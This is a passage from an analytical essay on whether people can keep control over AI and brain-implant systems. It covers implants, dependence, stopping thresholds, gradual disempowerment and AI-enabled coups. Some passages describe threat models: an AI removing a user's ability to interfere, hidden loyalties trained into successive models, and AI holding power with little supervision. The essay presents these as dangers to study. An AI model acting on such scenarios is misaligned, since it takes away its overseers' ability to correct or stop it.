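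Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, offers a simple model of this choice. A brain organoid is a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which surgeons might one day add to a person's brain. Kitamura assumes that whatever processing settles whether someone has validly consented must happen in her own brain. A machine can do some of the preparation, but she still has to take in what it sends, and the flow of information can't exceed the brain's capacity. In symbols,

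consent capacity = *g*(brain, flow) ≤ *g*(brain, brain)

where *g* increases with both quantities. The size of the machine doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If she can weigh 100 considerations an hour, she can weigh no more than 100 whether the machine produces a thousand or a billion.

In the model, an organoid raises the limit because Kitamura counts the new tissue as part of her brain. A larger organoid also puts her identity at greater risk, so she favors combining a smaller one with a machine. The model contains no measurements, and its main result follows almost directly from the assumption about where consent takes place. It is still useful as a statement of the problem, which is that a brain can keep up with the machine only by growing, and that growth might replace the person it was supposed to protect.

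### What a small part can control

A small part of a system can still control it. A homeowner who sets a thermostat with 32 settings supplies five bits of information, perhaps once a day, and the furnace heats the whole house to the temperature she chose. A court of nine judges can block a law that affects hundreds of millions of people. De Garis's ratio measures processing, but comparing how many calculations a company's directors and computers perform would not show who controls the company. Kitamura's limit applies to the number of matters a person can consider, not to their importance.

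A small part of a system stays in control as long as it knows enough to choose well and the rest of the system responds to it. Both conditions get harder to meet as the machine part becomes more capable. A thermostat can't tamper with its dial, but an AI whose goals conflict with those of the person joined to it would, as niplav points out, have a reason to remove her ability to interfere. An instruction such as "run the company well" is also open to many interpretations, unlike a thermostat setting of 20°C.

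Competition threatens the human part even if the machine is perfectly obedient. In niplav's account, the AI is the bottleneck of a joint system at first, because it is the weaker partner. Once it surpasses people at most of what the task requires, they become the bottleneck, and systems without people may outcompete the joint ones. Suppose a firm's machine needs 60 minutes to process an order and a person needs five minutes to approve it. These are the minutes per order as the machine improves:

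| Situation | Machine | Person | Total | Rival with no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| Machine becomes 100 times faster | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| An implant also doubles the person's speed | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| No implant, but one approval covers 100 orders | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

At the start, the rival is about 8 percent faster. After the machine improves, the rival is more than nine times faster, and the firm faces the same pressure to drop its human approver as to drop a stop. The implant narrows the gap, but the rival is still five times faster. In the last row, the gap is back to 8 percent because the person sets the terms for a hundred orders at once instead of approving each one.

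The last row suggests the opposite of Musk's advice. When the machine is much faster than the person, joining in more closely slows everything down, so she can best keep her place by stepping back from the details, as the homeowner does. She then has to trust the machine with the hundred orders she doesn't see. The firm might still keep her on every order if the mistakes she caught would have cost more than the delay, but that depends on whether people still improve the result.

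### Whether people still add anything

Chess was long the favorite evidence that humans keep their role as the machine part grows. In 2005, an online tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. Grandmasters with powerful computers took part, but two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat both a strong computer alone and stronger players who used their machines badly.

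Chess programs have improved enormously since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, almost every game now ends in a draw. A human partner now has little to add, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. The partnership was real but temporary, as Licklider had guessed such partnerships would be.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. It did worse mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. It showed more promise in tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments tested those.

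Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was stronger. In an experiment on classifying bird pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People who were better at the task overall were apparently also better at telling when to trust the AI.

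Those experiments appeared between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so the averages describe older AI systems. The pattern may still hold for newer systems, even if the averages change. If people add something mainly on tasks they do better than the AI, each improvement in AI reduces the number of tasks where they add anything.

Newer evidence suggests that communication between the person and the machine can also fail. In a study reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. Language models that read the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Some users left out important details, and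 some didn't use the model's suggestions. This gives some support to Musk's concern about communication, although an implant wouldn't help people convey the important symptoms if they didn't know which ones mattered.

In AI research itself, people still contributed a good deal in 2026, since OpenAI's agents often needed someone to intervene in their longer tasks.

None of these studies quite measures control. Each sets a goal in advance and scores how well the partners reach it. A person who lowers the partners' score at spotting fake reviews may still be the reason anyone is looking for them. But if she doesn't improve performance, her employer has no commercial reason to keep her, and her control depends on law, ownership or the employer's goodwill.

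### Devices that read from the brain

Human control depends more on whether a brain-computer interface only reads from the brain or also writes to it than on the machine's size or speed.

As of 2026, implants that read brain activity let some people with paralysis move a cursor, type, or talk through a computer. In a 2024 study from the University of California, Davis, a computer connected to 256 electrodes in the brain of a man with the nerve disease ALS correctly identified about 97 percent of the words he tried to say. He could converse at about 32 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech but much better than he could manage without the implant. Implants that stimulate the brain or nerves can reduce tremor, restore some hearing, or produce a limited sense of touch. All these uses are still far from thinking jointly with an AI. Musk told Wait But Why in 2017 that people without disabilities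 would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, but the main trials still enroll people with severe disabilities.

AI already makes brain-reading devices work better. In *Brain–Computer Interface Control with Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI "copilot" that estimated what the user was trying to do and helped complete the movement. Their device read brain signals through a cap of electrodes, without surgery. Four people, one of them paralyzed, had to move a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for half a second, then use a robotic arm to move four blocks. With the copilot, the paralyzed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't finish without the copilot.

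This is the best evidence that joining a person more closely to a machine can increase that person's control, since a paralyzed man set a goal and achieved it more reliably. But it comes from one man doing two simple tasks, in which the copilot had only a few possible goals to choose among. If he had wanted to leave the cursor somewhere that wasn't a target, the copilot might have pulled it away. A copilot gives its user control over the goals its designers anticipated, but may reduce control over others.

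A machine can also start reading brain activity too early. A slow electrical change called the readiness potential often starts building up in the brain a second or more before a voluntary movement. In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used it to test how late a person can change her mind. Participants played a game against a computer that read their brain activity. They earned points by pressing a button with one foot whenever they liked while a light was green. When the computer detected the buildup, it turned the light red, and anyone who pressed after that lost points.

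People could often cancel a movement after their brains had begun preparing for it, as long as the light turned red at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it turned red later, they started to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button all the way. So the early signal shows that a movement is likely, but the person can still call it off.

An implant that acted on the early signal would take away the user's chance to change her mind. If it sent a command 800 milliseconds before her muscles would have moved, it would act before the 600 milliseconds in which she could still have reconsidered. The designers could make it wait, but it would then lose some of the speed that people want implants for. People presumably need much longer to reconsider a more complicated decision, but the experiment doesn't show how long, because it tested only one simple foot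 movement.

A device that only reads brain activity can influence its user through what it tells her. In an Australian trial, 15 people with epilepsy received implants that estimated their risk of a seizure and showed it as a colored light on a handheld unit. Miletić and Gilbert (2020), in *Does AI Brain Implant Compromise Agency?*, observe that when an implant makes predictions to guide a person's decisions, more precise predictions leave a rational user less freedom to decide otherwise. If the device is right 95 percent of the time and she is right 80 percent, she should overrule it only when she has information it lacks. They think this limit may enhance her self-determination, because it directs her to the options most likely to achieve her goal. That seems right as long as the goal is hers and the 95 percent figure is accurate. Miletić and Gilbert also want future users to have training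 beforehand, to reduce the psychological harm of living with a device whose judgment seems better than their own.

### Devices that write to it

A machine that can write to the brain has more direct influence over it than one that can only read from it. niplav argues that people have some defenses against persuasion by speech, because their ancestors spent a very long time among others who tried to manipulate them, but that nothing comparable prepared the brain for hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Restricting the machine to one small region might not help much, because the brain doesn't consist of separate modules. An AI with read-only access couldn't take someone over this way, but it could learn a lot about her psychology and use that to choose what to show her on a screen. niplav isn't a neuroscientist, and no AI has tried any of this, so these arguments are reasons for caution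 but not established findings.

Deep brain stimulation provides some evidence. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends pulses through them, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator greatly improved his movement but also made him manic, and he got into serious financial trouble. When doctors turned the stimulator off, the mania went away but he could hardly move. They judged him competent to decide about his treatment only while it was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it turned back on, knowing that he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

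The off switch worked perfectly in this case, but the device affected the judgment its user would need to decide whether to turn it off. His doctors got around this by switching it off and asking him again. That required someone outside the coupled system, and it required that he could still think clearly with the device off. If an implant had guided someone's thinking for 20 years, that person might not be able to give a clear answer after it was switched off.

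One striking case doesn't show how common such changes are. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and reported in 2017 that some felt they had become more themselves. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen found that ethicists' many claims about altered personalities rested on little primary research. The effects of stimulation are also hard to isolate in people with Parkinson's disease, because the disease itself can change them and doctors often reduce their medication after the operation.

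These doubts are a good reason not to tell patients that the treatment will turn them into someone else. But the designer argument still has a problem, because it depends on the user's wish to stop being independent of the machine. The Dutch case shows that it sometimes isn't, even with a device that sends simple pulses and has no model of its user. A person considering a more capable implant could arrange for a clinician to switch it off at intervals and ask whether she wants to continue, but she would have to agree to this before the first pulse.

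### Which AI to merge with

niplav argues that even if engineers solved all the medical problems and gave everyone a fast, safe link, most proposals for merging would still amount to faster interaction. A person could probably do everything at a keyboard that she could do to an AI through an implant, such as judging its plans or inspecting its workings, but more slowly. If she has no method for making the AI safe at a keyboard, working faster won't give her one.

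Speed still helps, but it gives only a constant advantage. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as effective and the AI's abilities double every six months, the implant offsets six months of AI progress. Musk hoped to increase bandwidth by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gain in her effectiveness would offset about ten doublings, or five years, but she would have to think a thousand times faster as well as communicate faster. The people building more capable AI could also use the same implants, which might bring the next doubling forward.

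Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on niplav's essay, calls it quite dubious to create an aligned AI, one whose aims fit people's, by linking brains to computers. He considers the method superfluous because it needs an aligned AI to link with. That AI could also provide the link later if people still wanted it. Anyone who tried the method without an aligned AI would be giving a machine they can't trust access to their brain.

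This is a strong objection to merging as a way to make a powerful AI safe, but a weaker one to more limited uses. niplav suggests that a supervisor with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch a bad plan sooner, which would help with the time condition as a better alarm would. After collecting the arguments, niplav remained skeptical but considered research on these interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for AI safety as niplav had previously thought. The paralyzed man in Los Angeles could use his copilot without settling any of this because it could only help him move a cursor and some blocks, and he could take off the cap.

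## When stopping costs too much

A person can have a working stop, know that the machine is going wrong, and have plenty of time to act, yet leave it running because she needs what it does. This is dependence, a state in which stopping the machine part would itself cause serious loss. Dependence is a reason to doubt the last part of premise 4 of the designer argument, that people can use the stop without unbearable loss.

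### From Butler to Joy

This worry predates the computer. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its more advanced machines, and includes the treatise that persuaded it to do so. According to the treatise, people can't destroy all their machines, because without any, even knives and clothes, they would die out within six weeks. It recommends destroying every machine they can spare, and quickly, because rebelling later will cause even more suffering.

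Butler also explains how people got into this position. The machines "serve that they may rule," since people who use them prosper and outcompete those who don't. The argument doesn't depend on machines scheming, an idea Butler may have meant as a joke. Each user has a good reason to adopt one more machine, and as a side effect, giving them all up becomes harder.

The argument reached a wide audience when Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage he had found in a book by Kurzweil. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

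In Kaczynski's account, people lose control without choosing to hand over power and without machines seizing it. They let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, and eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people can't turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide."

A stockpile of food would help Butler's people through their six weeks, but Kaczynski's people would still not know how to run a power grid. Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody will keep such skills. Some industries pay to preserve them. Airlines, for example, train pilots to fly without the autopilot.

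Joy also asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about people merging with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this, but dependence grows in much the same way.

People may avoid stopping a machine even when their survival isn't at stake. Tyler warned that this could happen with regular inspections. An owner who switches off a very useful machine for a day loses a day's work, even if the inspection finds nothing.

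### The stopping threshold

Suppose that stopping a machine would certainly prevent a harm of size *H*, that the harm has probability *p* if the machine keeps running, and that stopping costs *C*. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If the possible harm is 1,000 and the cost of stopping is 1, the owner should stop the machine once the probability of harm passes 0.1 percent. If she comes to depend on the machine and the cost rises to 100, she should wait until the probability passes 10 percent. If the cost rises above 1,000, as in the case Kaczynski's passage describes, no probability is high enough to justify stopping.

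A higher threshold takes more evidence to reach. Suppose the owner at first sees a 0.05 percent chance that the machine will cause the harm. Warning signs then appear one at a time. Each is three times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't, so each one triples the odds.

| Warnings so far | Estimated probability of harm | Stop if it costs 1? | Stop if it costs 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | No | No |
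| 1 | 0.15% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.45% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.3% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3.9% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 10.8% | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one warning arrives each month and the harm happens just after the fourth. An owner who could stop at low cost would have stopped three months earlier, but the dependent owner is still running the machine. Her calculation is correct, since a 3.9 percent chance of harm makes the expected harm 39 and stopping costs 100. Her mistake, if she made one, was letting the cost of stopping get that high.

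The cost may also keep rising while she collects evidence. If the cost doubles every year, so does the threshold, and an estimate that starts lower and grows by half each year will never reach it. Some failures come without a series of small warnings, so the first convincing evidence is the harm itself. The US regulator left the Boeing 737 MAX in service after the first crash and grounded the fleet only after the second. Cost may not have been the main reason for the delay, but grounding a fleet is expensive, and a cheaper stop would have needed less evidence.

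### What happened when widely used services failed

A run of failures in November 2026 showed how much people depend on a few computer systems. On 13 November, a fault in a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network led to the longest nationwide ground stop in the United States in 25 years (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The stop lasted more than four hours. Konkel (2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*) put the number of delayed flights at more than 10,000.

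AI doesn't seem to have caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop. Officials blamed aging equipment and ruled out the agency's new AI system, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had set off a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) later reported more specifically that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages.

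The ground stop partly supports premise 4, because officials stopped flights even though doing so was very expensive. The danger of flying without a working network was obvious and aircraft on the ground are safe, so the probability of harm was far above any reasonable threshold for stopping. But the stop protected passengers by halting the service, and a better fallback would have kept at least some flights moving.

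Two days earlier, a Microsoft outage had interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot around the world. Microsoft traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Services from one supplier can be poor backups for each other. A company that had planned to use Teams if its email failed would have lost both.

On 17 November, an internal network that the National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline during scheduled maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the agency had been patching recently discovered security flaws and that some systems did "not come back up." Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI had helped find those flaws, which connects it to the outage at most indirectly. The case shows that stopping a system carries the risk that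 it won't restart. An organization that has experienced this may put off its next planned stop.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Some hospitals postponed non-urgent operations, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. The same fault therefore cost similar companies very different amounts, partly because some could restore their schedules faster than others.

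These failures mostly involved ordinary software, and people restored the services within hours or days. They are good evidence that modern organizations find even a short stop painful, but they don't show whether people could manage without such a system for a month, as they might have to if they stopped an AI because it was dangerous.

### Making a stop cheaper

A defender of the designer argument can reply that dependence is a design choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that stopping a system is less disruptive when people have a fallback, keep the expertise to work without the system, and have tested the switch.

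The numbers in the table show how much this could help. Suppose a hospital uses one AI for ten jobs, and shutting down all ten would cost 100. If only the drug-ordering work looks dangerous and the hospital can halt that alone for 10, the threshold falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the hospital would stop after three warnings instead of five. If the whole system looks dangerous, spare staff and a second supplier might cut the cost of a full shutdown from 100 to 20. The threshold would then be 2 percent, and the hospital would stop after four warnings.

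Only regular drills can show whether the true cost is 20. A hospital that switches to its backup on a quiet Sunday each month will discover that a password has expired or nobody remembers the procedure. If a system fails to restart, as happened at the NSA, it is better for the staff to learn this at a time they have chosen.

A second AI is a useful backup only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), for example, considers an AI whose designers have given it the goal of shutting itself down but have made this very hard to do. The AI does useful work for years, people come to depend on it completely, and then it finds a way to shut down. People could go back to earlier AI models, but if the AI succeeded because of some widely publicized discovery, those models might shut down too.

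People are a more independent backup, but they need to know the work, and operators lose skills they don't use. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that when companies replace junior staff with AI, they also cut off their supply of future experts, a result it calls "capability debt." A company saves money within the year but may not notice the missing experts until it needs them. On this view, a manual fallback can look adequate for a decade while the people who could operate it retire.

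### Who has reason to pay

All of these measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fallback costs a firm 3 a year, and the firm has a 2 percent chance each year of having to stop its AI. The fallback cuts the cost of a stop from 100 to 20 for the firm and from 150 to 30 for its customers.

The fallback saves the firm 80 when it is needed, or an average of 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 a year. That is less than its yearly cost of 3, so the firm doesn't buy it. But the fallback saves the firm and its customers 200 in total, or an average of 4 a year, so it would have been worth buying. The calculation also leaves out anyone the AI might harm if the firm kept running it to avoid the cost of stopping.

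Goldstein (2026) argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the November outages exposed a blind spot in how company boards think about return on investment. The example suggests that boards may have this blind spot because preventing an outage brings in no revenue and much of the benefit goes to other people.

Customers with a lot to lose, such as hospitals and banks, have a reason to demand fallbacks in their contracts. Insurers could charge less to firms that hold drills, and governments could require drills. The company selling the AI can attract cautious buyers by making its product easy to leave, but it can charge customers more if they can't leave.

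Public ownership doesn't solve the problem by itself. The government had money and warnings, but the air travel network still failed. Audits had for years criticized billions of dollars in delayed, noncompetitive contracts while technology kept breaking down, according to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* (2026).

### Gradual disempowerment

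Fallbacks are more likely to exist if the people who would benefit can insist on them. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that ordinary people could lose much of this power without any AI trying to take it, a process they called gradual disempowerment.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them reasonably content. People also produce and spread culture, and cultures that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and produces most of the culture, these pressures weaken.

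Weakness in one area could spread to the others. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts in culture, because people get the values they use to govern the economy and the state from it. Distorted values lead to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts values further. The paper treats social media as proof that this is already happening. That is too strong, since researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done.

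The process might begin with teams of people and AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with these teams before they compete with AI working alone. For example, reporters who let an AI assistant choose their stories might publish twice as many as colleagues who choose their own. A newspaper under pressure would prefer the faster reporters. The news would gradually reflect human judgment less, even though a person approved every article and could have rejected it.

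States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of the argument about governments. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares a state that taxes AI instead of workers with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in those countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore supports the worry that citizens will lose influence more than the worry that they will lose income, and suggests that institutions built beforehand can preserve both.

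A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* objects that AI systems that accept correction would solve the problem. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) assumes that designers know how to build AI that shuts down when asked, and still finds eight ways people could permanently lose their influence. In one, a shutdown would do so much damage that nobody dares to order it. People who profit from the machines lobby to keep society dependent on them, play up the uncertainty about what a shutdown would do, and may sabotage efforts to make one safer. In another, a firm that switches off its AI has to put people, who are slower, back in charge, so it loses to firms that keep theirs running. The firms could agree to stop together, but each would gain by waiting for the others to stop first.

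A commenter on that work replied that people don't have this kind of control now, since even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to turn off a data center, they couldn't reliably make it happen. This is a fair warning against overstating how much control people have had. But citizens today can strike, quit or refuse to enforce an order, and the argument is that these threats will lose their force when nobody needs their work.

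### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that much of this could happen to most people, but doubts that it would happen to everyone. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI can invest their money for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He thinks that all humans losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

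Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so people who live on capital need the state to keep protecting their interests. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The pensioner also has nothing to bargain with if state policy changes.

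Kulveit also questioned whether those with formal power would still have real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. This shows how an office can outlast its power, but it is a poor example of a gradual and peaceful loss. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne in 1688. People would notice if AI systems took power from governments in the same way.

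Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. People think about what is happening to their societies, and they organize, resist and fight over new technology. He expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of AI, possibly set off by the mere expectation of what AI will do, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank.

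This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička offers his historical comparisons only as a guide to what might happen. Workers can demand fallbacks, ownership or a legal veto if they organize while their employers still need them, but they have to rely on votes and sympathy if they organize after AI has replaced them.

Davidson is hopeful because the slow pace lets people study the problem as it develops. They could then respond better than they could today, since they would probably understand it better and might have AI to help them. But under the stopping threshold, better evidence helps only if it improves faster than turning back gets harder. A country that waited 20 years to see whether it had given its machines too much control might get a clear answer only after the last people who knew how to run its power grid had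 retired.

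## How people in control can misuse it

If the designer argument succeeds, the machine halts on command, people notice trouble in time, and they can bear the consequences of acting on it. A human is then in control, but everyone else is safe only as long as that human means well.

People in control of a human-machine system can misuse it in three ways. They can run it for a harmful purpose, stop it when others need it, or use it to control the people connected to it. Being able to stop the system protects against a harmful purpose only if someone other than the person misusing it can do so. The same ability can also be used to harm people, as when a supplier cuts off a service they need.

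### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow ordered Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses the case to show how much can depend on whoever has to carry out an order.

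In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle. In their scenario, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company deliberately replaces soldiers, civil servants and workers with machines loyal to one person. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, rulers slowly stop needing people. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning and hacking. They think a coup using such systems could happen even in an established democracy.

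A president could openly make military AI loyal to the president by having it put the president's commands above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might eventually buy drones that would obey the company head during a coup. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

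The 2026 post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release publicly, already reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Such disruption is much smaller in scale than taking over a country.

Machines that stop on command make such a coup easier. A plotter who thought his drones might turn on him would hesitate to launch them, but if he can reliably stop them, he can correct them and try again. Only people with the right authority can stop the drones, and in a coup that means the plotter. Unlike the drones, each human soldier can stop taking part without anyone's permission.

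Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The probability that all ten go along is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Ten obedient machines would always go along. If the commanders were instead replaced with ten copies of one AI model whose makers tried to teach it to refuse, with a 30 percent chance of success, the coup would go ahead with probability 70 percent, because the copies all behave alike. Using different models from different companies would restore some of the lost protection. The 3 percent figure is too low for real commanders, because they watch one another and their decisions are far from independent.

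### Proposed remedies and their critics

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want audits that look for hidden loyalties, openness about what the newest models can do, monitoring of AI systems for suspicious activity, and security that keeps insiders from tampering with training. These safeguards have to be in place before AI can seriously help someone plotting to seize power. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power, though no one person could remove government oversight. They also think even powerful people have reason to support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in control.

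A critic who commented on the report suggested that leaders who believe its warning might install their own allies at the AI companies, so that anyone who seizes power is on their side. Another commenter replied that such alliances break easily and that leaders would do better to join with everyone else to prevent a coup. The critic agreed but pointed out that during the Cold War both superpowers kept installing dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.

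Another critic asked whether preventing a human takeover might be a mistake. Suppose a takeover by people would destroy 10 percent of the future's value, a takeover by AI would destroy all of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent. The expected loss from AI is then 20 percent, so a human takeover that ended the race to build AI would do less harm.

The calculation works only if a human takeover removes the danger from AI, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. Most people would oppose the plot, so a plotter can't use many people to check the machines. He has to give AI systems enormous power with little supervision, and a system with its own aims could most easily keep that power under those conditions. Most of the proposed safeguards work against both dangers. An audit for hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive, for example, may also find goals nobody intended.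 The critic's point still applies to any safeguard that prevents a coup by making AI harder to correct.

### Stopping a system that others need

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara, which said it had paid in full, went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Two months later, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after *The Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

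Many people would approve of one of these decisions and object to the other, but they would disagree about which. A supplier that can cut off a customer who misuses a system can also cut off one who hasn't misused it, and the customer may have no say beforehand.

A blackmailer can profit just by threatening to shut down a system that people depend on. If a shutdown would cost a hospital 100, the hospital saves money by paying any ransom below 100, not counting any later demands. A fallback that cuts the cost of a shutdown to 20 also cuts the largest ransom worth paying to 20. Greater dependence on a system therefore makes people more vulnerable to anyone else who can shut it down.

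People can lose a system they need without anyone wishing them harm. Rita Leggett received a seizure-warning implant in an Australian trial, and it changed her life. Then its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and she was told to have it removed. Jessica Hamzelou reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device and offered to remortgage their house. She was the last person in the trial to give up her implant.

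Retinal implants from the American company Second Sight gave more than 350 blind people limited artificial vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the implants after it ran into financial trouble. Users whose equipment broke had to look for spare parts themselves, and some lost their artificial sight.

The designer argument is about the power to stop a machine, so it doesn't cover these patients, who needed the power to keep one running. A company could help them keep it running by setting aside money for long-term support, or by agreeing to release its designs if it closes so that others can make repairs. Both cost money, and patients have little bargaining power once the device is in their heads.

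### Sharing the stop among five people

If one person could misuse the power to stop a system, an organization can divide that power among several people. For example, five people might share it, each with an independent 0.1 probability of acting badly. Those who act badly choose to halt the system when they shouldn't and refuse to halt it when they should. The others always choose correctly.

If any one of the five can halt the system, a wrongful halt happens unless all five behave well, so its probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Bad actors can block a rightful halt only if all five are bad, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If three must agree, a wrongful halt needs at least three bad actors:

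10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

Three bad actors are also enough to block a rightful halt, since they leave only two people to vote for it. That probability therefore rises from 0.00001 to the same 0.009. The other possible rules give these results:

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that a rightful halt is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
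| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The best number of votes to require for stopping the machine depends on how bad it is to fail to stop it compared with stopping it wrongly. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the occasions for them are equally common, three votes is best. If failing to stop it is a hundred times worse, two is best. For a machine that could do irreversible harm within seconds, collecting even a second vote may take too long.

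These figures depend heavily on the five acting independently, which they probably won't. They may work for the same company, read the same misleading briefing, or owe their jobs to the same person. If there is a 5 percent chance that one leader has appointed, bribed or frightened at least three of them, the probability of a wrongful halt under the three-vote rule rises from 0.009 to about 0.058. Adding more people appointed by the same leader wouldn't help much. Choosing people from organizations with different interests would help more, though they might take longer to agree.

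### Controlling people through an implant

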